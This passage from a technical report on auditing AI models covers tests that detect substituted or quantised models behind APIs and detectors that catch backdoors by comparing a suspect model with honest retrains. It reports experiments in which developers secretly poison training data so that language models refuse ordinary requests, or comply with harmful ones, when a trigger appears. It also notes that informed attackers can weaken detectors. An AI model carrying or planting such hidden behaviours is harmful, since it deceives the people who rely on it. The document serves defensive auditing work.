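### Other ways to check a served model

The *rank-based uniformity test* of Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, needs only one answer per prompt from the API. This makes the audit harder to recognise, since repeating a prompt could alert a dishonest provider. The auditor generates 100 answers to the same prompt with the reference model and scores all 101. Each score is the average logarithm of the answer's token positions in the reference model's lists of tokens, ordered from most to least likely. If the two models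 are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 101, so its percentiles over many prompts should be uniform. The auditor checks this with a Cramér–von Mises test. *DiFR* (2025) points out that this method needs the reference model's token probabilities, whereas the MMD test needs only text from both sides.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider who sends a varying share of queries to a substitute model. They summarised each test's power across all shares as a score from 0 to 1. A test that rejects 5% of the time regardless of the model would score 0.05. With 100 API queries, the rank-based test scored 0.39 on 4-bit Gemma and the MMD test scored 0.21. On 4-bit Llama the two were nearly equal, at 0.64 and 0.63. Neither reliably detected the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. Both easily detected hidden instructions that made a model ignore its safety training,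 with scores of 0.86 to 0.90 for the rank-based test and 0.75 to 0.82 for MMD. The rank-based test also did better on models fine-tuned on 500 examples, some harmless and some harmful.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, were more pessimistic about text-based methods. The MMD test detected quantised versions of three smaller models less than 20% of the time. On 70-billion-parameter models, its power fell to about the false-alarm rate when the provider used the 8-bit version for only a fifth of the answers. One of the smaller models was Llama-3 8B, for which Gao and colleagues had reported a detection rate of 79% with 8-bit weights. Prompt language had a strong effect in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so the choice of prompts could explain part of the disagreement.

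| Method | What the auditor needs | What it detected | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test | Several answers per prompt from both models | Most 4-bit versions, fine-tuning, swaps between families | Several 8-bit versions, a small share of substituted answers |
| Rank-based uniformity test | One answer per prompt from the API, 100 from the reference, and the reference's token probabilities | 4-bit versions, hidden instructions, fine-tuning, swaps | 8-bit Gemma and Mistral |
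| Trained text classifier | Thousands of answers from both models | Swaps between different models | 8-bit versions, with accuracy near 50% |
| Comparison of log probabilities | Log probabilities from the API and a reference copy | Quantisation and small version changes, according to Cai and colleagues | Nothing specific, but software and hardware also change the values |

Two later methods reduce the cost of such audits. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) repeatedly requests a single token and runs a permutation test on the average log probabilities. *API-TAIL* (2026) evaluates the API's answers under the claimed model, so it doesn't need to generate reference answers for every prompt.

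### Why these tests reject honest retrains

All these methods check whether the model behind an interface is the same model the auditor has a copy of. In the retraining test, the auditor has no such copy. Honest retrains also have different output distributions, so the null hypothesis of equal output distributions is false even for an honest suspect. The PolyPythias models, for example, disagreed on many multiple-choice questions.

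Suppose two honest retrains answer a yes-or-no question slightly differently, one saying yes 50% of the time and the other 55%. With the exact-match kernel, MMD² is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. When there are only two possible answers, the permutation test amounts to the usual comparison of two percentages, which gives approximately these rejection rates at the 5% level:

| Answers from each model | Chance of rejection |
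|---|---|
| 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 61% |
| 2,500 | 94% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% |

The gap between the models is the same in every row. Gretton and colleagues show that the smallest distance MMD can detect shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so with a hundred times as many answers, the test can detect a gap a tenth as large. With enough answers, a tester will reject every honest suspect whose outputs differ at all in a way the kernel can detect. This is pseudoreplication again, because the permutation test shuffles answers as if each came from an independent run of the recipe.

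Collecting fewer answers doesn't solve the problem. The false-alarm rate then depends on how far apart honest retrains are, which the tester hasn't measured, and the smaller sample also makes real alterations harder to detect.

Rejecting the suspect only if it differs from every reference doesn't help either. This would extend the rule that Gao and colleagues used for 32-bit and 16-bit weights, which is valid because an honest endpoint matches one of the two versions exactly. An honest suspect doesn't match any of the references, however many the tester trains, so with enough answers it differs significantly from all of them. Pooling the references' answers fails for the same reason. A single honest model's distribution generally differs from the pool's, which is the average over nineteen models.

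### Ranking the models by MMD

The repair is to use MMD only as a distance and leave the p-value to the rank test.

1. Fix the prompts, the kernel, the decoding settings (such as temperature and maximum length) and the number of answers before looking at the suspect.
2. Collect m answers to every prompt from the suspect and from each of the n references.
3. Estimate MMD² for every pair of models on each prompt, including every pair of references, and average over the prompts.
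4. Use these averages as the distances in the rank test.

The permutation test on answers is no longer used. Instead, the distances between reference models show how much honest models differ, and collecting more answers only makes the estimates of those distances more precise. Negative estimates are not a problem because the rank test uses only the order of the estimates.

Ranking models by their mean MMD² has a simple geometric meaning. Let μ̄ be the average of the mean embeddings of all n + 1 models. Apart from sampling error, model i's score is

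Tᵢ = ((n + 1)/n) × (‖μᵢ − μ̄‖² + V),

where V is the average squared distance of all n + 1 models from μ̄. V is the same for every model, so the test ranks models by how far they lie from the centre of the group.

Suppose that 19 honest references answer yes to a question 41%, 42%, and so on up to 59% of the time, and that an honest suspect answers yes 55.3% of the time. With a million answers from each model, the standard error of a difference is about 0.07 percentage points. The suspect differs from its nearest reference by 0.3 points, or more than four standard errors, so a test of equal outputs rejects equality with every reference. In the rank test, nine references are further than the suspect from the average of all twenty models, so p = 10/20 = 0.50. If the suspect instead answers yes 70% of the time, it is the furthest from the average, and p = 1/20 = 0.05.

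For the position-matching kernel, the tester can count how often each model uses each token at each position and compare the tables of counts, instead of comparing every pair of answers. This requires a small correction for the pairs in which an answer is compared with itself. With twenty models, the tester can compute all 190 distances from twenty tables per prompt.

A similar fix works for the rank-based uniformity test. The tester makes one extra retrain and keeps it out of the ranking. The tester uses this model's token probabilities and answers to compute the Cramér–von Mises statistic for the suspect and every reference, then ranks the models by that statistic instead of converting it into a p-value. This requires only one answer per prompt from each ranked model, so it suits a suspect that the tester can reach only through an API.

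The published power figures don't apply to the repaired test. Gao and colleagues measured whether a distortion exceeded sampling noise, but here it has to exceed the variation between honest retrains. Their test often detected 42 steps of gentle fine-tuning because it compared the model with its own earlier version. A change that small might go undetected against references trained from other initial weights. The best kernel may also differ, since a kernel that detects a distortion well may detect seed differences just as well. Gao, Zhu, Cai and their colleagues did not compare retrains of one recipe, so the tester has to measure power with positive controls.

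### More answers or more retrains

Collecting answers takes much less compute than retraining, so the tester should usually collect answers until sampling noise no longer matters. A simplified case shows roughly how many are needed. Suppose the score is the share of yes answers to one question, and only high shares count as suspicious. Suppose also that honest retrains average about 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that an alteration raises the suspect's share by 15 points. With m answers per model, sampling adds about 0.25/m to the variance of 0.0025 among honest retrains. If the scores follow a bell curve, the rank test's power at the 5% level is approximately as follows.

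| References | Answers per model | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 100 | 60% |
| 39 | 100 | 64% |
| 19 | 1,000 | 82% |
| 19 | 10,000 | 84% |
| 19 | Unlimited | 85% |

With 100 answers, sampling noise is as large as the spread between retrains. Collecting 1,000 answers instead raises the test's power by 22 percentage points, while adding twenty training runs raises it by only four. Collecting more than 1,000 answers adds little power.

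The tester can use the references alone to decide how many answers to collect. To do this, the tester splits each reference's answers into two random halves and estimates the MMD² between them. Both halves come from the same model, so the true value is zero and the scatter of the estimates shows the sampling noise at half the sample size. If that scatter is small compared with the variation in MMD² between references, collecting more answers will hardly help.

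Effort is often better spent on more prompts. Gao and colleagues found that power rose with the number of prompts when they kept the number of answers per prompt constant. Averaging over many prompts should also even out some of the quirks that honest retrains show on individual prompts. However, it also dilutes a planted behaviour that affects only a few prompts, especially one that needs a rare trigger.

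If the interface returns token probabilities, the tester can avoid much of the sampling noise. For the first token of an answer, the exact-match kernel makes MMD² equal to the sum of squared differences between two models' probabilities. The tester can compute this sum without sampling if the interface returns every probability. Many APIs return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, so the tester should then apply the same cut-off to every model.

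### Same prompts, settings and sample sizes

The tester must also collect answers from the suspect in the same way as from every other model. The most obvious risk is a difference in decoding settings. When Gao and colleagues compared a model at temperature 1 with the same model at 0.5 or 1.5, their test detected the difference at least 97% of the time. If the references run at temperature 1 and the suspect's provider uses 0.5 without disclosing it, the tester will probably reject the suspect even if it comes from the same distribution as the references. A hidden system prompt or a different prompt template has a similar effect. Gao and colleagues had to change their template for the Llama-3.1 models because the default one inserted the current date and the APIs' templates did not.

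Very small formatting differences can also affect the MMD test. In an audit by Zhu and colleagues, it rejected one company's version of Mistral 100% of the time. The API left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one position. Restoring the space lowered the rejection rate to 21%. Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test had rejected only 19% of the time before the correction. A tester who uses a position-matching kernel should therefore clean all the answers with the same script and read some of them before computing anything.

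Software and hardware also affect the output. Cai and colleagues had two models always choose the most likely token, which should remove all randomness. Even so, the answers from API services never exactly matched those from their own machines on 100 prompts. If the tester has the suspect's weights, it is best to run every model with the same software on the same kind of chip. If the suspect is only available through an API, the tester could ask the provider to serve the references in the same way. Otherwise the test may reject the suspect because of how the provider runs it, even if its training was the same.

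The sample sizes must match on every prompt, even with the unbiased estimator. When they differ, that estimator is still correct on average, but the smaller sample makes the distances noisier. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) treats this case in detail. The simpler estimator, which includes each answer's match with itself, is worse because it adds a positive bias that grows as the sample shrinks. For a yes-or-no question with shares near 50%, each model adds about 0.5/m to the estimate, where m is its number of answers. With 100 answers, the suspect adds about 0.005, which equals the true MMD² between two models whose shares differ by five percentage points.

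If a spending limit or rate limit leaves the tester with only 200 answers per prompt from the suspect, the tester should also use 200 per prompt from each reference. Gao and colleagues gained a little power in their own test by adding more answers on the reference side only, but the ranking needs the same number from every model.

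## Published detectors that compare repeated training runs

Nobody seems to have published the complete test, with independent retrains, a rank-based p-value and measured power. Several research groups have built parts of it to detect *backdoors*, which are planted behaviours that respond to a trigger. Most assume a client who pays a cloud provider to train a model and wants to check that the provider followed instructions. The client compares the provider's work with other runs of the same recipe. The detectors differ in where those runs start, how long they last, and how large a difference the client tolerates.

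### Replicate Training To Detect

Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, consider a client who can hire several providers but can't be sure that any particular one is honest. One provider's server trains the whole model and returns a checkpoint every k steps. For some of these stretches, the client sends the starting checkpoint to all n servers and asks each to run the same k steps. The client assumes that at least h of the servers are honest, and that malicious servers neither cooperate nor plant the same backdoor. Their method, Replicate Training To Detect, then works as follows:

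1. Compute the distance between every pair of returned models and sort the distances by size.
2. Find the h(h − 1)/2 consecutive distances with the smallest variance, and treat this cluster as the distances between honest servers.
3. Sort the tested server's distances to all the others, and look for h − 1 consecutive ones that resemble the cluster.
4. Reject the server if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 1% level finds no such match.

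The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares two samples. For every value x, it computes the share of each sample that is at or below x. Its statistic is the largest difference between the two shares, which is 1 when the samples' ranges don't overlap.

Jia and colleagues mostly measure distance with *Zest*, which compares how models' outputs change when parts of an image are hidden. The client divides each reference image into segments, hides some of them at random, and records the model's output. A linear model, fitted separately for each image, then predicts the output from which segments are hidden. Its weights show how much each segment counts towards each class. The weights for all the images together form a signature of the model, and the Zest distance is the cosine distance between two signatures.

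The main experiments used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs. Each of 15 runs compared eight honest servers with eight malicious ones, which used eight variants of five published attacks. In the standard setting, the replicated stretch lasted five epochs and began halfway through training. The method caught all 120 malicious servers and wrongly rejected one of the 120 honest ones.

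The detector missed none of the 120 malicious servers, but they were not independent trials. The eight in each of the 15 runs shared a starting checkpoint and were compared with the same honest servers. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate would be about 2.5% if all 120 were independent, and about 18% if the eight in each run were always caught or missed together.

In some runs the starting checkpoint already contained a backdoor. Honest servers still passed, which is the correct result because the method checks only the training that followed. For one type of attack, Jia and colleagues varied how well the backdoor worked. Even when its trigger succeeded no more often than chance, the malicious models were clearly further from the honest models than the honest models were from each other. The method seems to detect a different training process whether or not the result is harmful, which is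 also the aim of the retraining test.

### What the p-values mean

Every malicious server in these experiments got a p-value below 0.001, which can't be literally right with so few models. Under the null hypothesis, the tested server is one of eight honest ones, so a rank test can't give a p-value below 1/8, or 0.125.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can reach a much lower p-value because it counts distances instead of models. Eight honest models give 28 distances, and the test compares them with seven distances from the tested server as if all 35 were independent. The p-value reaches its minimum when the two samples don't overlap. This minimum is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose 7 items from 35, or about 0.0000003. The table shows the minimum for other numbers of honest servers.

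| Honest servers | Distances compared | Smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value | Smallest rank-test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 and 2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 6 and 3 | 0.024 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 10 and 4 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 15 and 5 | 0.0001 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 28 and 7 | 0.0000003 | 0.125 |

The third column shows why Jia and colleagues needed about six honest servers for an accuracy above 95%, however many servers there were in total. With four or fewer, the test can never reject at the 1% level. In an experiment with five servers, three of them honest, malicious models got p-values around 0.2, the minimum possible in that case. For small groups, Jia and colleagues replaced the test with a rule for spotting outliers. It made no errors in their experiments, but they describe its cut-off as arbitrary.

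The p-values of honest servers are distorted too. An honest server's seven distances to the other honest servers are also among the 28 in the cluster, and this overlap between the two samples makes the p-values too large on average. Their mean p-value was about 0.69 when the starting checkpoint was clean, while valid p-values without ties would average close to 0.5.

The overlap also limits how small an honest server's p-value can be. If the cluster contains exactly the 28 honest pairs, the most extreme result occurs when the server's seven distances are the seven largest. The largest gap is then 0.75, which gives p = 0.0015. The one honest server that the method rejected had a p-value of 0.002 after rounding, so it may have been the most distant of the eight honest servers, with the seven largest distances.

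Jia and colleagues point out that a threshold of 0.001 would have avoided this error with no downside. If the cluster is right, the false-alarm rate at that threshold is zero, not one in a thousand, because no honest server can get a p-value that low. If the cluster is wrong, the rate is unknown.

The cluster can be wrong because the client selects it from the same data. Suppose one honest server lies somewhat further out than the other seven. The search for the smallest variance may exclude that server's distances and select others that are similar in size. The server's distances then don't overlap with the cluster, so the test can give this honest server a tiny p-value.

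The measured accuracy is still 239 out of 240, but it is an experimental result for these networks and attacks, and the detector has no guaranteed false-alarm rate.

A tester who trains the references on trusted machines doesn't need the cluster search, since only the suspect model is in doubt. The tester can instead rank the suspect's checkpoint among the reruns.

### Distances, failures and cost

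Jia and colleagues compared five distances: the cosine distance between the weights, the same distance after reordering one model's units to match the other's, the cosine distance between outputs, linear CKA on the last layer, and Zest. In the standard setting, all five put the honest pairs in a separate cluster. The two weight distances became unreliable at learning rates below 0.01, where honest and malicious pairs overlapped. Reordering the units made almost no difference, because models trained from the same checkpoint for a few epochs still have their units in matching positions, whereas independent retrains do not.

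CKA separated the groups, but Jia and colleagues preferred Zest because it takes less computation and needs only the model's outputs. The comparison doesn't show which would have more power among full retrains, where honest models differ more.

The method failed when the learning rate rose from 0.01 to 0.1, because honest models then ended up so far apart that the client could no longer identify their cluster. A client ordering a new model can choose a lower rate, but a tester with a finished suspect model must use the rate in the stated recipe. Many recipes start with a high rate and lower it later, so the early part of a run may be hard to check this way.

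Starting the stretch from random initial weights, with the usual learning rate, lowered the accuracy to 74.0%; guessing would give 50%. Jia and colleagues consider this a minor weakness because a backdoor planted only at the very beginning tends to disappear during later training. They confirmed the disappearance for one network on CIFAR-10.

In another experiment, three honest and two malicious servers fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to sort news articles by topic, and the method classified all five servers correctly. With only three honest servers, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test could not have rejected anything at the 1% level, so this result presumably depends on the replacement rule.

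Zest works only for classifiers, and Jia and colleagues knew of no suitable distance for models that generate text. MMD between sampled answers and CKA between activations can both be computed for such models, but no published work uses either to compare a suspect model with independent retrains.

Replicating m stretches on n servers costs

m × k × (n − 1)

extra training steps. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 run consists of 45 stretches of 2,000 steps. With 16 servers, checking one stretch adds 30,000 steps, a third of the original run. Checking three stretches costs as much as a whole extra run and covers 6.7% of the training. Checking all 45 would take 15 extra runs, so for the same price the tester could train 15 full references instead.

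### Rerunning a single step

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) shortens the stretch of training being checked to a single step. Its method, Proof-of-Training-Steps, has an auditor work alongside a language model's developer. After a step, the developer reports the new weights and the batch of data that supposedly produced them. The auditor restores the previous weights, repeats the step for only the last layer or last few layers, and measures the Euclidean distance between the reported and recomputed versions of those layers. The auditor rejects the step if the distance exceeds a threshold set at a quantile of the distances that honest reruns produce.

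The method can skip the other layers because it covers only one step. The last layer's gradient depends on the weights before the step, which the developer and the auditor share, so updating the earlier layers in that step doesn't affect it. In an honest step, the two results therefore differ only through rounding and whatever randomness the auditor can't reproduce. From the second step on, the developer's earlier layers have changed and the auditor's have not, so the comparison gets worse with every step.

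Seddik and colleagues tested four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In one attack, the developer secretly replaces part of the batch with examples that teach the model to refuse ordinary requests when a trigger is present. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused with and without the trigger, for three shares of poisoned examples.

| Model | 10% poisoned | 25% poisoned | 75% poisoned |
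|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 56 with, 8 without | 88 with, 32 without | 89 with, 80 without |
| Falcon3 1B | 43 with, 11 without | 70 with, 15 without | 75 with, 15 without |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16 with, 6 without | 69 with, 22 without | 85 with, 80 without |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25 with, 9 without | 84 with, 46 without | 87 with, 82 without |

With 75% poisoned examples, three of the models refused most requests even without the trigger, so ordinary use would reveal the damage. Lower poisoning rates are harder for a detector to catch. A second attack, which made models comply with harmful requests after a trigger, worked less well. It succeeded 2% to 18% of the time with 10% poisoned examples, and 17% to 61% of the time with 75%.

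When the auditor checked only the last layer, poisoning 10% of a batch clearly increased the distance in most models. The exception was Llama, where the increase appeared only at 50%, even though the refusal attack worked better on Llama at 10% than on any other model. Checking a few more layers largely fixed this. Verification was sometimes three times as fast as the training step.

Seddik and colleagues report the distance in the dishonest case divided by the distance in the honest case, so a ratio near 1 means that the auditor sees nothing unusual. A ratio of 2 could be strong evidence of dishonesty or none, depending on how much honest distances vary. The published ratios alone don't give the false-alarm rate or the power, which are the shares of honest and dishonest steps, respectively, that fall above the threshold.

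The auditor could turn the threshold into a rank test by measuring the developer's step and the honest reruns against one extra rerun. The test would require an honest developer's step to be exchangeable with the reruns, and it might not be if the developer and auditor used different hardware. Seddik and colleagues assume that both use identical hardware.

An auditor needs no threshold when the developer has prepared for exact replay. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a way to audit fine-tuning that a client has outsourced. The provider saves regular checkpoints, records the loss and the size of the weight change at every step, and seals these records with hashes before the auditor chooses which steps to check. The auditor then replays the chosen steps from the nearest earlier checkpoint. In separate experiments, Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models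 with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

To save work, the auditor checks steps with unusual records more often than other steps. The group of most unusual steps included 9 of the 15 steps that used a wrong learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 in which the provider had skipped the update. Compared with choosing steps at random, this method shortened the audit by 49% and 67% in two cases with wrong learning rates and lengthened it by 38% in a case with skipped updates. This kind of replay doesn't check the declared data for harmful examples.

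### Comparing two providers' models

In *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the client orders the same model from two providers and compares the results. Unlike the detectors described so far, this one doesn't need a shared checkpoint. It has two stages.

In the first stage, the client searches for a trigger, which is a small pattern and a mask that sets where the pattern covers the image. The search favours patterns that push a model's output towards one particular result and lower the CKA between the two models on the altered images. A pattern that does both suggests that at least one model has a backdoor. In the second stage, the client fine-tunes each model on 10% of the clean data. Fine-tuning tends to weaken real backdoors, so the client flags a model if the trigger's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points.

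The second stage matters because the search can also find patterns that cause errors in honest models. In a comparison on six models, the search alone had false-positive rates between 10% and 30%, and adding the fine-tuning check reduced them to zero.

Wang and colleagues report that their detector was more accurate than earlier ones by 5.4 percentage points for ordinary image classifiers, 1.6 points for models trained to match images with text, and 11.9 points for models that generate text about images. In tests on 20 clean and 20 backdoored ResNet-18 classifiers per attack, the detection rate was 97.5% to 100% and the false-positive rate was at most 5%. For LLaVA, which generates text, the detection rate was 90% to 95% and the false-positive rate was at most 10%.

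The samples are small. The LLaVA tests used ten clean and ten backdoored models per attack, and finding no false positives among ten models is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 26%. Some reported rates, such as 92.5%, aren't possible with twenty models, so they are probably averages over repeated runs.

CKA looks much more sensitive here than in the rare-feature example. At the deepest of four layers in ResNet-18, it was 0.872 for clean models and 0.427 for backdoored ones, compared with 0.974 and 0.945 at the first layer. CKA is probably more sensitive here because the search adds the trigger to every image before comparing the models, whereas an ordinary probe set rarely or never contains the trigger. The high sensitivity therefore depends on finding the trigger first.

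The method has no null distribution. The 20-point cut-off is fixed in advance, and with only two models the client can't tell how much two honest providers' models would differ. The clean and backdoored CKA values have no measure of spread, so they can't serve as a null distribution either.

A tester could calibrate the method by running the whole search on the suspect and every reference, always against the same extra retrain, and then ranking the models by how far the trigger's success falls after fine-tuning. With 19 references, this takes 20 searches and 20 rounds of fine-tuning. The test's statistical power is unknown.

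### A detector based on full retrains

The published method closest to the retraining test is in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026). In its scenario, a consumer protection authority secretly orders a model from a training service. The authority knows the data and the recipe, and it trains its own models for comparison, each with new initial weights and a new data order.

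In this study, the dishonest provider creates a backdoor by adding a foreign category of images to one of the classes. For example, it adds pictures of fruit and vegetables labelled as horses, and the model learns to classify fruit as horses. These backdoors have no fixed trigger pattern, and the model stays as accurate as a clean one on ordinary images.

For each dataset, Berta and colleagues trained 14 clean and 14 poisoned models. They ran the same probe images through two models at a time and computed the cosine distance between the models' raw output scores for each image. They used the standard deviation of these cosine distances over all images as the distance between the two models. The authority rejects a model if its median distance to the clean models exceeds the threshold that best separates the other clean and poisoned models.

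The measure of success is Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. With 14 models of each kind, J = 0.86 means 26 correct decisions out of 28. The table gives J for normally trained models.

| Dataset and network | Test images as probes | Training images as probes | Random noise as probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
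| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Imagenette (ten kinds of object), ResNet-18 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Imagewoof (dog breeds), ResNet-18 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| VGGFace2 (100 people's faces), ResNet-18 | 0.50 | 0.71 | −0.43 |

The first column is encouraging for the retraining test. None of the probes showed the foreign category, yet full retrains from fresh weights were often enough to recognise a poisoned model. The attack had side effects that the authority could measure without knowing what the provider had added. For example, Berta and colleagues noticed that poisoned models often assigned many unfamiliar images to the poisoned class, even though those images had nothing to do with the backdoor.

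The method was much less reliable on dog breeds (Imagewoof) and faces (VGGFace2). Berta and colleagues tested 100 combinations of probe set, distance and averaging method on four groups of CIFAR-10 and Imagenette models, then kept the distance and averaging method that worked best overall. They did not use Imagewoof or VGGFace2 to make that choice, so the lower scores on those datasets may better indicate how the method would perform on a new task. In the face dataset, the provider also changed only one class in a hundred, which could dilute the effect across the probe set.

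Results improved when the recipe included *adversarial training*, in which the network learns from images that an algorithm has slightly altered to mislead it. With test images, J reached 1.00 on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, though stronger alterations lowered it to 0.86 on Imagenette. An authority that orders a model in secret can ask for adversarial training, but a tester who receives a finished suspect can't change how the developer trained it.

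The threshold doesn't control the false-alarm rate, because it weighs false alarms and misses equally and depends on the poisoned models in the pool. Adding models improved J only slightly once the pool had more than a few of each kind, but a rank test at the 5% level would require five more clean models.

Berta and colleagues warn that their method could also reject a provider who merely trained for fewer epochs than agreed. They consider this a false positive because they are looking for backdoors, but the retraining test would be correct to reject the model, since it didn't come from the stated recipe.

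### Why results from short reruns do not carry over

The detectors can be arranged by how much their honest runs have in common.

| Detector | Starting point | Length of each run | Honest runs available | Basis of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seddik and colleagues | Same checkpoint | One step, last layers only | Reruns by the auditor | Quantile of honest distances |
| Jia and colleagues | Same checkpoint | Usually five epochs | Eight in the main design | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test against the tightest cluster |
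| Wang and colleagues | Separate training runs | Full | At most one besides the suspect | Fixed 20-point drop after fine-tuning |
| Berta and colleagues | Fresh initial weights | Full | 14 | Best split between clean and poisoned models |
| Retraining test | Fresh initial weights | Full | At least 19 for a 5% test | Rank among the references |

A simplified calculation shows why honest reruns from one checkpoint stay so close. Each step moves the weights by the learning rate η times a gradient, which consists of an average direction that all honest runs share and random noise of typical size σ that depends on the batch. After k steps, the shared part is the same in two honest runs. Only the noise separates them, and because it points in different directions each time, it largely cancels out. The typical distance between the runs is

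η σ √(2k).

A planted behaviour adds a push of size b in a consistent direction at each step, which moves the weights by ηkb over k steps. Over 2,000 steps, the push adds up to 2,000 times its single-step size, while the noise separates two honest runs by only about 63 times its single-step size. A push about 3% as large as the noise in a single step is therefore enough to move the weights as far as honest runs differ from each other. Honest runs should stay even closer together when they cover whole epochs, because every honest server sees the same examples and only their order and random alterations differ.

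The calculation assumes that the average gradient stays nearly constant, which is reasonable only over short stretches of training with a moderate learning rate. Large steps take two runs into regions with different gradients, and the runs then drift apart for reasons other than noise. This is consistent with the failure at a learning rate of 0.1. The assumption is also poor in the first epochs after random initialisation, when the gradients change quickly.

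Full retrains start from different weights, so the assumption fails from the first step. Honest models differ in everything that chance decided over the whole run, and a planted behaviour has to stand out against all those differences. The 99.6% accuracy reported by Jia and colleagues therefore doesn't estimate the power of the retraining test. Their 74.0% for stretches that begin at random weights doesn't either, because those runs stopped after a few epochs, and networks may behave more alike by the end of training. The figures from Berta and colleagues are more relevant, but they come from small image classifiers and one family of attacks. None of these studies tested a large language model against an ensemble of full retrains.

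Providers who know how a detector works can sometimes weaken it, so it is likely to be less accurate against informed attackers than against unsuspecting ones.

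## Measuring the chance of catching a planted behaviour

The power formula for the rank test requires an estimate of how far an alteration shifts the suspect's score. That shift depends on what the attacker planted and which inputs the tester uses. The tester can derive part of this relationship from theory, but has to measure the rest by planting behaviours and trying to find them.

### How often the behaviour appears

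Let P be the distribution of an honest model's answers, and Q the distribution of answers while the planted behaviour is active. If it is active in a share ε of answers, the suspect's answers follow the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. Mean embeddings are averages, so they mix in the same proportions:

μ_suspect = (1 − ε)μ_P + εμ_Q.

Subtracting μ_P leaves ε(μ_Q − μ_P), and the length of that difference is the MMD:

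MMD(suspect, P) = ε × MMD(P, Q).

A behaviour that is active in 1% of answers therefore moves the suspect 1% of the way from P to Q, so the MMD² that the tester estimates is only a ten-thousandth of MMD²(P, Q). As long as ordinary answers vary, the sampling noise in that estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of answers. If the behaviour is active in a fraction ε of answers, the number of answers needed to detect it grows as 1/ε².

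A tester who can recognise the behaviour on sight needs far fewer prompts. The chance that N independent prompts all fail to elicit it is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when N is about 3/ε. The table compares the two approaches for a question that an honest model answers yes half the time and the altered model always answers yes while the planted behaviour is active. The middle column gives the sample size needed for an ordinary comparison of the two models' percentages of yes answers to have 80% power at the 5% level.

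| Share of answers affected (ε) | Answers per model to detect the shift | Prompts for a 95% chance of eliciting the behaviour once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,600 | 29 |
| 1% | 157,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 15.7 million | 2,995 |

The rank test can detect a planted behaviour from a single occurrence. Suppose the tester decides beforehand to count a behaviour that honest retrains never show, and gives 299 prompts to the suspect and to each of 19 references. One occurrence ranks the suspect above all 19 references, which is significant at the 5% level. When ε is 1%, the suspect has a 95% chance of showing the behaviour at least once, so the test has 95% power.

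A single occurrence in the suspect no longer stands out if honest retrains also show the behaviour, even rarely. If they show it in 0.1% of their answers, the chance that at least one of the 19 references shows it is 99.7%.

### The limit set by honest retrains

The 1/ε² rule compares the suspect with its own unaltered version, which the tester doesn't have. The references differ from that version by chance. Suppose honest retrains typically lie 0.05 apart in MMD, MMD(P, Q) is 1 and ε is 0.01. If the planted shift is orthogonal to the differences between honest retrains, the suspect's typical distance from a reference is

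√(0.05² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.051,

compared with 0.050 for an honest model. (If the shift happens to line up with the difference between the suspect and a particular reference, the distance can be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.06.) Collecting more answers only measures the 0.051 more precisely.

How much this matters depends on how widely honest models' distances vary. For illustration, suppose honest retrains vary independently in ten directions, with the same normal distribution in each. With 19 references, a 5% significance level and unlimited answers, the rank test has approximately the following power.

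| ε | Typical distance from a reference | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 5% |
| 1% | 0.051 | 6% |
| 2% | 0.054 | 12% |
| 3% | 0.058 | 28% |
| 5% | 0.071 | 94% |
| 10% | 0.112 | Over 99% |

Power rises steeply once the planted shift is as large as the usual distance between retrains. If honest retrains varied in a hundred directions instead of ten, their distances from the centre would be more alike, so the test could detect a smaller shift. Even then, power at ε = 1% would be only a little over 10%.

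The tester can raise the power further by choosing prompts that elicit the behaviour more often. In this example, increasing ε from 1% to 5% raises the power from 6% to 94%, which no number of extra answers could do.

The chance of catching a behaviour also depends on how evenly it is spread over the prompts, because the MMD ranking uses the average of MMD² over prompts. A behaviour that appears at random in 1% of the answers to every prompt adds 0.01² = 0.0001 to the average. One that appears in every answer to 1% of the prompts and in none to the others adds 0.01 × 1² = 0.01, a hundred times as much. The typical distance is then 0.112 instead of 0.051, although both behaviours affect the same share of answers. A tester who pools all the answers before comparing models loses this advantage in catching concentrated behaviours.

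A narrower score can also help. For example, a count of brand recommendations leaves out chance differences between retrains in other behaviours, whereas MMD adds up the differences in every direction the kernel registers. But to choose a narrower score, the tester has to guess what the attacker planted.

### Four kinds of planted behaviour

An *always active* behaviour, such as a constant preference for one brand, appears on every probe where it is relevant. If half the probes ask for shopping advice, ε can be large. Detection then depends on whether the change exceeds the spread between honest retrains. The rank test had a calculated power of only 38% for a shift like the one that swapped pronouns caused in BERT.

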